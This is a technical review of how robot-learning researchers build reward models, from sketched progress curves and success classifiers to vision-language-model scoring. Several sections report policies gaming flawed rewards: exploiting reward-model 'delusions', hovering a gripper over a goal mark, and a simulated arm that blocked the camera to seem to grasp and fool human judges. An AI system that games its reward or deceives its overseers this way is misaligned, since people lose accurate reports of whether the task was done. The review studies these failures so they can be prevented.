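The policy trained only on lifting data failed all 30 lifts, which can't be luck. Although those episodes were the most relevant ones, a narrow dataset leaves more actions untried, which creates more opportunities for extrapolation error. Cabi and colleagues likewise conclude that diverse data is essential for standard algorithms like theirs. Random movements, which are easy to collect, seem to have helped too, though the evidence for that is weaker.

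The results show that sketched rewards can work on hardware, but not how much the sketches contribute, because the researchers did not train a policy on the same archive with plain success labels for comparison.

### Delusions

The first reward models for a task were often wrong. Cabi and colleagues call high rewards for unwanted behaviour "delusions", and report that policies in the early rounds often exploited them. They attribute the problem to gaps in the training data. The first sketches came from demonstrations and from other tasks, but a new policy could bring the arm and the objects into arrangements that appeared in neither, and the model sometimes gave those frames a high reward.

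When a policy on the robot showed such behaviour, an annotator drew curves for some of the episodes to correct it. The researchers retrained the reward model with the new curves and trained another policy on its rewards. They typically repeated this two or three times per task, until they found the model's predictions satisfactory. A few newly annotated episodes could change the rewards of thousands of others, because the new model relabelled the whole archive.

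Somebody had to run the flawed policy on a real arm to discover the problem. The researchers set aside about 10% of the sketches for validation, but these came from the same pool of episodes, so they couldn't reveal errors in situations nobody had sketched. A reward model could therefore do well on validation and still give a high score to something absurd.

Cabi and colleagues describe the delusions in one short paragraph, without giving an example, a count or the size of the mistaken rewards. They also don't report how many of the final sketches were corrections, how well the policies performed before those corrections, or what made the predictions "satisfactory". All the published success rates come from policies trained after the corrections. A laboratory copying the method could estimate how much work the first sketches would take, but not how much work it would take to find and fix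 errors.

It is also unclear whether any delusions remained in the final reward models. If they did, they would not have inflated the success rates, because a person judged the test attempts.

### Withholding reward in unfamiliar situations

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained a reward model on labelled camera images and then used it to train a policy in simulation. In the lifting task, the arm grasped the object and dropped it, but kept its high reward because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. In both tasks, the policy's actions produced images unlike any in the reward model's training data.

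Xu and Denil's solution needs no further human labels. They train a second network, $D$, to recognise situations in which the reward model is reliable, and set the reward to zero everywhere else:

$$\hat r(s) = \begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The labelled frames clearly show familiar situations, but no frames are known for certain to show unfamiliar ones, and the robot's own experience contains both. If training treats all of that experience as unfamiliar, $D$ learns to reject good behaviour along with bad, and the policy stops receiving any reward.

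Positive-unlabelled learning is a way of training a classifier from one set of sure positives and one mixed set. Assume that a share $\eta$ of the mixed frames is really familiar. Let $L_{\text{mixed}}$ be the average loss from calling the mixed frames unfamiliar, and $L_{\text{labelled}}$ the average loss from calling the labelled frames unfamiliar. The loss on the truly unfamiliar frames then follows by subtraction:

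$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{unfamiliar}} = L_{\text{mixed}} - \eta\,L_{\text{labelled}}$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5, $L_{\text{mixed}}$ is 0.8 and $L_{\text{labelled}}$ is 1.4. The right-hand side is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so $L_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ is 0.2. Most of the high mixed loss came from familiar frames, which $D$ was right not to reject. A large network can memorise its training frames and push the estimated difference below zero, even though a real loss cannot be negative, so the method also limits how far the estimate can fall.

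In the simulated lifting task, this version came close to a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers also tried a common safeguard, taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, but on a simulated walking task the policy soon got worse because none of the models was reliable in the new situations. Their own method depends on a good value for $\eta$. They tried several values and found that 0.5 worked best for lifting, but such a search is much harder on a real arm than in a simulator. The method also withholds reward from good solutions that look unfamiliar.

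Xu and Denil did not test the method on hardware. Their policies received exact object positions, and only the reward model relied on images.

### Demonstrations in place of curves

By the same reasoning, demonstrations of the task can replace reward labels altogether. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes ORIL, which trains a reward model to distinguish demonstration frames from those of all other stored episodes. ORIL uses this model to label all the frames with rewards, then trains a policy offline with CRR, the weighted form of cloning from the TriFinger comparison.

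Some of the other episodes are also successes, and a model that learned its training labels perfectly would give them zero reward. In Żołna and colleagues' data, about a quarter of all episodes succeeded, but only one in sixteen of those successes counted as a demonstration. To address this, they tried positive-unlabelled learning. They also tried preventing the model from using the first ten frames of an episode to tell demonstrations from the rest. The arm has not yet done anything meaningful in those frames, so this discourages the model from relying on irrelevant details such as the lighting.

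They tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated Kinova Jaco arm, each with 8,000 episodes, including 161 to 298 demonstrations. It beat cloning on all four. On stacking a toy banana, its return was 257, compared with 210 for the better form of cloning and 300 for CRR with the true reward. They say ORIL closely approaches the results with true rewards, but that claim is generous for the sliding task, where ORIL reached 214, compared with 312 with the true reward. They did not run it on a real robot.

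In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) asked how much labelling is enough. Using the same simulated arm and similar data, they compared episode labels, which record only that an episode succeeded at some point, with frame labels, which record success or failure at every moment, as a simplified sketch might.

A label on a whole episode doesn't show when the success happened. The researchers first guess a time $t_0$, the same for all demonstrations, and label every frame before it 0 and every later frame 1. They then split the data in half, train a model on each half and use each model to relabel the other half. After a few repetitions, the labels depend less on the initial guess. When the labels are on individual frames, the researchers train on the labelled episodes and treat every unlabelled frame as a failure. This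 assumption is often false, but it exposes the model to many more situations.

Both approaches came close to the results with true rewards, while cloning the demonstrations reached only a third to two thirds of that level. The first approach used 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, and the second used frame labels on 16 to 47 episodes. Giving the second approach eight times as many labelled episodes hardly changed its results.

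These numbers don't include the 59 to 101 episodes per task that Konyushkova and colleagues labelled to choose among many candidate reward models, which is more than the second approach used for training. The experiments took place only in simulation, and all the labels came from the simulator's true reward, so there were none of the disagreements that led Cabi and colleagues to rank frames.

CRR still did well with a learned reward, but D4PG, the kind of algorithm that Cabi and colleagues ran on the real arm with sketched rewards, learned nothing useful. Konyushkova and colleagues suspect that CRR is more robust because its policy can only copy recorded actions, and the rewards only affect which ones it copies. D4PG may have been able to use the sketched rewards because they had several rounds of correction and a more varied archive, but nobody has tested this explanation.

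### Descriptions from crowd workers

People have to produce new curves and demonstrations for each task. A written description of what happened in a video can be used for many tasks, because a failed attempt at one task is usually a success at another. If a robot reaches for a pen and bumps the drawer shut, the episode is a good example of "close the drawer".

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* and tested it on a real Franka Panda arm at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. They took 3,000 episodes from another project's half-trained policies and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe each one as a command. They collected two descriptions per episode and discarded episodes in which workers saw the robot do nothing or couldn't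 tell what it was doing.

Their reward model, LOReL, takes the first image of an episode, the current image and a command, and predicts whether the change between the images fulfils the command. A positive example pairs the first and last images of an episode with that episode's description. Negative examples either pair a command with images from an episode that has a different description, or keep the right command but swap the first and last images, so that "open the drawer" is paired with images of a drawer closing.

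To act, the robot uses a second network that predicts future camera images. It imagines the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, scores each predicted image with LOReL and carries out the best sequence. The researchers gave it five commands and ten trials for each:

| Command | LOReL | Without swapped images |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
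| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

The swapped images made no difference to reaching, but without them the robot almost never moved an object. A model trained only on mismatched commands can get most examples right by checking whether the arm is near the object named in the command. That shortcut wrongly marks "open the drawer" as done every time the gripper touches the handle. The swapped images show the same drawer and the same arm, so the model has to learn which way the drawer moved.

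The descriptions also contain errors. Two workers may describe the same action in different words, and training then treats a correct match as a negative example. The model compares only two images, so it can't judge how the robot got from one to the other. For example, Nair and colleagues note that it can't represent the task of closing a drawer slowly. A drawn curve doesn't have this limit in principle, though Cabi and colleagues' reward model also scored one moment at a time.

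### Marking events in place of drawing curves

Newer systems still rely on people to judge progress, but annotators no longer have to provide a full curve. In *HELP* (2026), they mark only the moments when the task's state changes, such as a failed grasp, a dropped object or a recovery, and give each a positive or negative progress value. *Grana* (2026) compares labelling methods directly, using 12 annotators and 100 episodes. When annotators assigned progress numbers directly, 76% of the annotations were acceptable and each minute of video took 2.6 minutes to label. When they divided the episode into subtasks and rated the quality of the actions, 90% were acceptable and the time fell to 1.5 minutes. This fits the earlier finding that people are more consistent at judging progress than at putting numbers on it.

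Using no human labels takes the least work. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that treats each frame of a successful episode as closer to completion than the frames before it. This makes large amounts of old video usable, but the assumption fails whenever a robot drops a block halfway through and picks it up again. The frame with the block back on the table would get a higher label than the earlier frame with the block in the air, whereas a person drawing a progress curve would have drawn a dip.

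*Event2Reward* (2026) restores those dips without asking annotators for numbers. It uses elapsed time as the label for smooth successes and adds annotations for stalls, setbacks and recoveries that specify only which of two moments shows more progress. The reward model learns the numbers from these comparisons, much as with the ranking loss of 2019. Human annotators and a large AI model (GPT-5.6 Sol) labelled the real-robot recordings independently and agreed on the main category for about 88% of the 8,146 recordings compared, so using machine labels alone would have changed the category of roughly one recording in eight.

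## Rewards computed from camera images: success classifiers and goal images

Progress curves and event marks take people time to produce for every new task. The camera images are already in the recordings, so many researchers compute the reward from them. They either compare each image with a picture of the goal or train a network to recognise success.

### Pushing data recorded without a reward

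*Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (Finn, Goodfellow and Levine, 2016) introduced a large dataset of robot arms pushing objects in bins. The dataset contains images and arm movements but no rewards, because it was made to train a network to predict the next camera images from the current ones and a planned movement. *RoboNet* (Dasari, Ebert and colleagues, 2019) pooled recordings of this kind from several types of arm.

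A user can add a goal to such data afterwards, for example by clicking on a pixel of the object and on the place in the image where that pixel should end up. The robot then plans with the prediction network, as LOReL does, and carries out the push that should bring the pixel closest to that place. This needs no tag or tracker, but the goal specifies the position of only one point on the object, so a stapler can end up with its clicked corner in the right place and still point the wrong way.

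A photograph of the finished scene specifies the whole object. The simplest reward is then minus the squared pixel distance between the current image $I$ and the goal image $I_g$:

$$r = -\sum_i (I_i - I_{g,i})^2$$

where $i$ runs over all the pixels. The trouble is that this formula counts every pixel equally, and most of them have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a camera takes greyscale pictures of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table has a brightness of 0.8. A cube covers 100 pixels at 0.2, and the arm, when in view, covers 1,000 pixels at 0.3. The goal picture shows the cube on its mark and the arm out of view.

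| Current image | Squared pixel distance |
|---|---|
| Cube not moved at all, arm out of view | 72 |
| Cube on the mark, whole room darker by 0.1 | 100 |
| Cube on the mark, a 400-pixel mug (brightness 0.3) moved elsewhere on the table | 200 |
| Cube on the mark, arm still beside it | 250 |

The untouched cube differs from the goal by 0.6 at each of 200 pixels, 100 where the cube is and 100 where it should be. The squared differences sum to 200 × 0.36 = 72, so the only failure in the table gets the best score. A robot maximising this reward would score better by pulling its arm out of the picture than by pushing the cube.

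The distance also stays at 72 until the cube begins to overlap its goal position, so pushing the cube most of the way there does not increase the reward.

VIP (2022) and LIV (2023), two methods from Ma and colleagues, replace the pixel comparison with a learned one. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It is trained on videos so that the distance between a frame's embedding and the last frame's embedding tends to shrink as the video goes on. LIV also trains on text, so a sentence can replace the goal image. With a good embedding, a darker room would barely change the distance, and each centimetre the cube moved toward its goal would reduce it. But this is not guaranteed in a new scene. If the hand's position changed along with progress in the training videos, the distance may still depend more on the arm than on the cube.

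A goal picture also shows only one way to succeed. Singh and colleagues chose their book-shelving task to illustrate this. The shelf had several empty slots, and putting the book in any of them counted as success. Their robot usually chose the slot nearest to its starting position. If the goal had been a picture of one filled slot, the robot would have had to carry the book to that slot from wherever it started.

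### From a probability to a reward

A success classifier can accept several outcomes because it learns from many labelled images instead of one. It outputs the probability that an image shows a completed task. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training real robot arms, describe a common way to turn this probability into a reward:

$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

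The logarithm is the natural one, so the reward is zero for certain success and negative otherwise.

| Probability of success | Reward per step | Total over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −461 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −69 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −1 |

When the reward is the natural log of the classifier's success probability, raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 3.91 to the reward per step, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only another 0.68. This can help learning, because the robot gets credit for reaching states that look a bit more like success. But it also means that an image the classifier is unsure about earns nearly as much reward as an image of a finished task.

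Suppose the cube task runs for 100 steps. Pushing the cube to the mark takes 60 steps, during which the classifier outputs a success probability of 0.01. The cube then stays on the mark at 0.99 for the other 40 steps, and the total log-probability reward is about −277. Now suppose the classifier wrongly outputs 0.9 when the gripper hovers over the mark and hides it. The robot can get there in 10 steps and hover for the other 90, for a total of about −56. To beat that, the robot would have to push the cube to the mark within about 11 steps. Even if the classifier gave the hovering gripper only 0.5, the total would be about −108, still far better than the 60-step push.

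Such a mistake may hardly affect the classifier's measured accuracy. If one test image in 10,000 shows the gripper over the mark, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. But the trained policy would spend 90% of its time with the gripper there. False negatives are less likely to draw a policy toward the wrong states, but they can keep it from finding a good solution.

A neural network classifier's output often jumps from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the image, which makes the reward effectively sparse. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output with mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. In simulation, mixup greatly improved performance on opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it on pushing.

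### Using the policy's own states as failures

Showing the classifier more failures should reduce false positives, but nobody can photograph every failure in advance. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which gets negative examples from the policy itself, so the user supplies only examples of success. As Luo and colleagues explain in the SERL paper, VICE labels every state the policy visits as negative and updates the classifier after each round of learning.

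In the cube example, the policy learns to hover over the mark because hovering earns a high reward. Hundreds of images of the hovering gripper then enter the training set as failures, the classifier's output for them falls, and the policy has to find another behavior. The process resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A robot trained with VICE produces its images by moving things around.

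The difficulty comes when the policy succeeds, because its real successes also get negative labels. Take a plain classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and policy images, and suppose the policy's successes look exactly like the examples. If a share $q$ of the policy's images show success, the best possible classifier gives such an image the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

When 10% of the policy's images show success, the classifier outputs 0.91 for a successful image. The output falls to 0.67 at 50%, and to 0.5, which is chance level, when all of the policy's images show success. By then, the reward for doing the task correctly has fallen from nearly 0 to −0.69.

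That alone need not ruin the policy, since images of failure should still score lower. The outcome can be worse if the examples differ from the policy's successes in some irrelevant way. If someone photographed the examples in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the classifier can separate the two sets by the light on the table and give every real success a low score. The positive-unlabelled learning that Xu and Denil used addresses the same problem by assuming that some of the unlabelled images show success.

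The original VICE was also too slow for most real robots. According to Singh and colleagues, it needed millions of samples and usually tens of thousands of success examples when learning from camera images. It discarded old experience after each update, and it required an action with every success example, which a photograph doesn't provide. They changed the method to reuse stored experience and fill in the missing actions from the current policy.

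### Asking a person about the most promising image

Singh and colleagues also had a user label some of the images. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question, and the user answers whether it shows a success.

Active learning, in which a program selects its own training examples, more commonly chooses the image the classifier is least certain about. That worked poorly in experiments. Choosing uncertain images improves the classifier everywhere, including on many failures that the policy is unlikely to reach. A high-scoring image is either a success, which gives the classifier another example of success, or a false positive of the kind the policy is likely to exploit.

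Tests of the idea used a real Sawyer arm and 80 success images per task. The policy received only 84 × 84 pixel camera images. In the table, "queries" means this questioning without VICE, and the plain classifier is trained once and then stays fixed. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | Training steps | VICE with queries | Queries | VICE | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
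| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 6,200 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 25,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 19,000 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The plain classifier failed in all 30 trials, while the combined method succeeded in all 30. People labelled at most 0.4% of the steps. It is less certain whether VICE alone or queries alone works better, because their ranking reverses between pushing and shelving, and the results may depend on chance differences between training runs. In simulation, the researchers trained each method with five random seeds, and both of these methods succeeded in some runs and failed in others on the door-opening task.

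A true sparse reward also failed in nearly every run on the simulated door, although it contained no errors. The combined method succeeded in almost every run. A robot can evidently learn more from a learned reward with some errors than from a correct reward it almost never receives.

The cloth task also shows why the images matter. The researchers tried rewarding the arm for moving its hand to the final position from a successful attempt. The arm can measure its hand's position accurately without a camera. The hand moved there in a straight line, and the cloth didn't end up draped over the box.

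These policies each learned one task. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), a successor to the QT-Opt grasping project, applied image-based success detectors to many tasks on a group of real robots. Users defined a new task with examples of the desired outcome, and the robots could reuse experience from one task to learn another, much as reward sketching reused archived data by relabelling it.

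### Classifiers in current systems

SERL supports hand-written rewards, fixed classifiers and VICE. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with SERL, the choice depended on what the arm could measure. For inserting a component into a circuit board, they computed the reward from the gripper's position, assuming that the gripper held the component rigidly. For routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between two bins, they trained fixed classifiers. The policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each task. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 for the cable and 105 for the bins, where the robot had to learn both to move the object and to put it back.

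Its successor, HIL-SERL, adds human corrections during training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make a classifier for each task. An operator steers the arm through the task for about five minutes and collects roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier trained on these images gives a reward only when it classifies the task as complete.

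If the classifier accepts failures or rejects successes, the operator collects more examples of those situations. Unlike in VICE, a person decides which images are failures, so real successes keep their positive labels. However, the method depends on the operator finding the errors. The operator may think of a half-inserted memory card but not of an odd arm position that only a learning policy would try.

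The finished classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy on evaluation images, but with five failures for every success, a classifier that always output "failure" would reach 83%. More importantly, high accuracy per image doesn't ensure high accuracy per attempt, because the classifier checks a series of images and one false positive is enough to end an attempt with a reward. If a failed attempt contains 100 images and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of them, independently of one another, then 63% of failed attempts will earn a false reward. The real figure is lower because errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together.

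HIL-SERL nevertheless reached 100% success on all twelve individually trained tasks, including inserting memory cards, assembling parts of a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Behaviour cloning averaged about 50%. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. The classifiers were evidently good enough for these policies, but other parts of the system probably helped keep the policies from exploiting classifier errors. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and for most tasks a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. A policy that stays close to correct behaviour has fewer chances to find a failed state that the classifier labels a success. However, the policy that whipped a block out of a Jenga tower reached 100% with 30 demonstrations and no live corrections.

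Human help can distort learning even when the classifier is right. HIL-SERL warns against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot then overestimates the value of the states it was in before the takeover, including those where it was stuck.

Software guides now treat classifier training as a routine step. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to an open training package, describes two ways to label images. A person can press one key for success and another for failure while the robot moves. For tasks with a fixed end position, the software can instead label an image as a success when the gripper has reached that position. The second method takes less effort but has the same weakness as the straight-line cloth policy, since an empty gripper in the right place would also count as a success.

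In the guide's example setup, RLinf sets any success probability below 0.8 to zero. This removes the large reward that the logarithm gives uncertain images, but a failure scored at 0.8 or higher is still rewarded. The classifier's output then replaces the normal reward and triggers scene resets, so a false positive rewards the policy and ends the attempt before it can succeed.

### When the scene changes

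An accurate success classifier can start to fail after a small change in the scene, such as a moved lamp. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EvoHIL*, using a low-cost SO-101 arm that learned to push candy while the scene changed twice. They compared a fixed classifier with one that kept learning from the operator's confirmations of success. By the end, the fixed classifier scored about 46% for agreement with the human labels, and the updated one scored about 96%. The score gives successes and failures equal weight, so guessing would get 50%.

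These figures come from a single run, and the comparison favours the updated classifier. The test images came from the same growing collection that supplied its training data, so it may have been trained on some of them. Any image without a confirmation also counted as a failure, so some of the fixed classifier's apparent errors may have been real successes that the operator hadn't confirmed.

EvoHIL uses those same one-sided labels for training. An image becomes a positive example only if a person confirms the success. If only the classifier detects success, the robot still gets its reward, but the image goes into the training data as a provisional failure. This prevents the classifier from reinforcing its own false positives. The drawback, as with VICE, is that some real successes get negative labels, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the classifier's scores.

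Other safeguards reduce the damage from a bad update. The classifier gives a reward only if its probability exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive images. A retrained version must pass a test on held-out images before use, and the running classifier then moves only a tenth of the way towards it. The system does not recalculate stored rewards, which keeps them stable for the learner but also preserves old mistakes. With their sketched rewards, Cabi and colleagues instead relabelled the whole archive after every correction.

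### Choosing tasks that a detector can judge

In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to improve by copying its own successful attempts. They were interested in laundry, but narrowed the task to folding a single sock in half. A policy trained on 250 human demonstrations succeeded about 30% of the time. That was enough to begin collecting successes, but they needed a way to recognise them.

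The first detector was a script that checked the sock's shape and area. Its false positive and false negative rates were both around 20%. The second was a classifier trained on the final images of 200 demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled attempts. It was still wrong on about 15% of validation images. One common failure was a sock folded twice into a Z, which is hard to tell from a proper fold without depth information. Some results were hard even for people to label.

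Because most attempts fail, a 20% error rate makes more than 20% of the labeled successes wrong. Out of 100 attempts at a 30% success rate, the script would keep 24 of the 30 good folds and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so more than a third of the "successes" in the new training set would be failures. If the classifier's 15% error applied equally to both kinds of attempt, it would keep about 25 good folds and 10 bad ones, and nearly 30% of the training set would still be failures.

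The researchers tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, then gave up on the sock and switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. A script could check the colour of a few pixels at the hook and whether the gripper had stayed open for five steps, and manual checks found almost no errors. But the same policy's success rate fell over several hundred attempts in a day and recovered after the mitt had been left unused for some hours, probably because handling had bent it out of shape. They ended up using rigid objects, such as a roll of tape to hang on a hook and a nut to place on a peg.

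The study moved from laundry to tape partly because a camera can easily tell whether tape is on a hook. Mirchandani and colleagues argue that earlier work also favoured tasks with simple success checks and easy resets. High success rates in this field are therefore weaker evidence that robots can fold clothes than that they can do tasks where the finished state is easy to recognise. Singh and colleagues' cloth-draping task is an exception, though a cloth hanging over a box is probably easier to recognise than a correctly folded sock.

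### The hand in front of the camera

A detector can make errors even after plenty of training if the camera view misleads the people who label its data. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, where they picked the clip closer to the intended behaviour. A policy was then trained on the reward model. In one task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the human judges approved.

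The robot was simulated, although later retellings can give a different impression. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection whose summary mentions physical manipulation tasks. But OpenAI's announcement lists only simulated robotics and Atari games as test domains, and the research paper behind it, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), describes the experiments the same way. The case is still good evidence that a policy can exploit human judges.

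Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the single viewpoint. A camera records the direction of each object but not its distance. A hand 40 cm from the lens can cover the same pixels as one twice as wide at 80 cm. If the hand also hides the object, the image doesn't show whether the fingers are touching it.

A classifier, like a person, can't tell a real grasp from a fake one if both produce the same image. If half of the matching images show real grasps, the classifier's best possible output is 0.5. The logarithmic reward for a fake grasp is then −0.69, much higher than the −4.61 for an obvious failure. More labels from the same camera would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but wouldn't separate the real grasps from the fake ones. Xu and Denil's simulated arm, which blocked the camera's view of the objects, shows that learned rewards have the same weakness when no person is judging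 the attempts.

OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. On a real robot, a second camera can serve the same purpose. HIL-SERL uses wrist cameras and adds side cameras when the wrist view doesn't cover the whole task. For grasping, the older check of how far the gripper closed would probably also detect the false success, because fingers that are only in front of an object close on nothing.

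## General reward models trained on pooled robot video

General reward models are meant to avoid the need to collect new labels for every task. They use a video and a written instruction to score many tasks on many kinds of robot, including some with no labelled data. LOReL also took written commands, but it learned from one arm at one desk. Nearly all the newer models start from a vision-language model, a large network that takes images or video with text and answers in text. It has already learned from internet data what drawers and towels look like, but it may not have learned to tell a gripped handle from a nearly gripped one.

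### A vision-language model in place of the annotator

An intermediate approach keeps one reward model per task but gets its labels from a vision-language model instead of people. Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, used it to teach a Sawyer arm to pull a sleeve up to a person's shoulder. They had 485 recorded attempts, about 26,000 steps in all, from an earlier study with human participants. The recordings contained no rewards, and they included failures because the policy used in them came from a simulator and often worked imperfectly on real people.

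The researchers drew 4,000 random pairs of camera images from the recordings and asked GPT-4o which image in each pair was closer to the goal. GPT-4o first wrote a comparison of the two images and then chose one, or answered that it found no clear difference. The researchers discarded the undecided pairs and trained a reward model $r$ on the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two rewards into the probability that image $x_1$ is better than image $x_0$:

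$$P(x_1 \text{ better}) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_0)} + e^{r(x_1)}}$$

If the rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the rewards to make GPT-4o's choices more probable. Only differences between rewards matter, as in the ranking loss for drawn curves. The trained reward model then labelled every recorded step, and IQL learned a policy from the labelled data.

In tests with three garments and five trials for each, the policy and a behaviour cloning method both pulled the sleeve over about 90% of a manikin's arm. The researchers then used a second robot arm to imitate a person stretching the forearm away from the body. In this test, the policy covered 83% of the arm and the cloning method covered 32%. The cloned policy kept moving straight ahead instead of following the forearm, and the sleeve got stuck. The two methods differ in more than their use of rewards, so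 the comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

GPT-4o's labeling errors included classifying the person as already dressed in images from certain camera angles and once describing a clothes hanger that wasn't there. It was also unreliable on images taken moments apart, so the researchers compared only images separated by a minimum number of steps.

To test how many label errors the method tolerates, Venkataraman and colleagues reversed some correct labels in simulation. When the recordings came from a half-trained policy, drawer opening succeeded 95% of the time with the true reward and 52% with a quarter of the labels reversed. With expert recordings, it still succeeded 92% of the time with three quarters reversed, because IQL stays close to the recorded actions and an expert's actions are good regardless of their labels.

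### Making failures out of successes

A single reward model for many robots needs far more varied data than one dressing study provides. Open X-Embodiment, the obvious source, pools about a million real episodes from 22 kinds of robot, but nearly all of them show a robot succeeding because laboratories recorded most of them for behaviour cloning. A reward model trained only on these episodes could label every one a success and almost always be correct.

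For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in the pool, gave them the top score, and made failure examples from the same videos in two ways. The first was to change the instruction. GPT-5 mini described the video and planned instructions that the robot's actions would fulfil only partly or not at all, a smaller model wrote them out, and GPT-5 mini rejected inconsistent ones. The second was to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the robot had finished.

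Scores run from 1 to 5 and depend only on the final state, however long the robot took. Suppose a robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove, where the pepper lands on its side and several other vegetables stay on the counter. The same video can then illustrate every score:

| Score | Meaning | Instruction paired with the video |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All requirements met | Put the pepper in the pot |
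| 4 | One minor requirement missed | Put the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | Put the pepper on the shelf |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | Put all the vegetables in the pot |
| 1 | No relevant change | Clean the pot |

Lee and colleagues use the shelf as an example of partial success and the dirty pot as an example of no success. The instructions for 2 and 4 are invented to fit their rubric. The shelf example gets partial credit because the robot moved the right object, though a pepper in a pot is arguably no nearer to the shelf than it was on the counter.

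Cutting the video short gives another set of scores for the original instruction. An episode that ends with the gripper closing on the pepper might get a 2, and one that ends with the pepper in the air above the pot might get a 3.

Because both methods use videos of a competent robot, neither shows real failures such as dropping the pepper or knocking the pot over. To include such failures, Lee and colleagues added RoboArena, a collection of policy tests in which people chose the tasks and scored the attempts from 0 to 100. Lee's team converted these scores to the five-point scale. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of the training examples, about one in six.

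RoboReward's developers chose a five-point scale after comparing types of reward in simulation. Policies trained with a learned yes-or-no success label did markedly worse than those trained with a learned progress score. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to apply consistently. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) rescales RoboReward's scores to between 0 and 1 to match yes-or-no rewards.

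### How accurate the scores are

The RoboReward data has 45,072 training examples, 6,232 validation examples and 2,831 test examples. No original task description appears in more than one of these sets. One person checked each test example and discarded it if the score looked wrong. Lee and colleagues then used the test set to compare 22 vision-language models, including two they had made by training the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models on the RoboReward data.

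The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$ over $N$ episodes:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

If a model gives three episodes the scores 4, 2 and 5 and the correct scores are 5, 2 and 3, its error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. If the correct scores from 1 to 5 were equally common, a model that always gave a score of 3 would have an error of 1.2.

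| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

These results date from January 2026, and the general-purpose models in the comparison came out in 2025 or earlier. The results show that a small model with specialised training could match or beat the large models of that time, but they don't show how it compares with the large models of late 2026.

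GPT-5 mini's second place also calls for some caution, because the model planned the made-up failures and checked their scores. The human checkers could also read its reasons while they decided. Examples it would have scored differently were therefore less likely to reach the test set.

The overall error depends heavily on the made-up failures. It averages 23 groups of episodes, one for each original dataset, so RoboArena counts as one group although it contains 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes. On RoboArena, where the failures are real and people scored them, reward training reduced the 8B model's error only from 0.847 to 0.768, while its overall error fell from 0.892 to 0.665.

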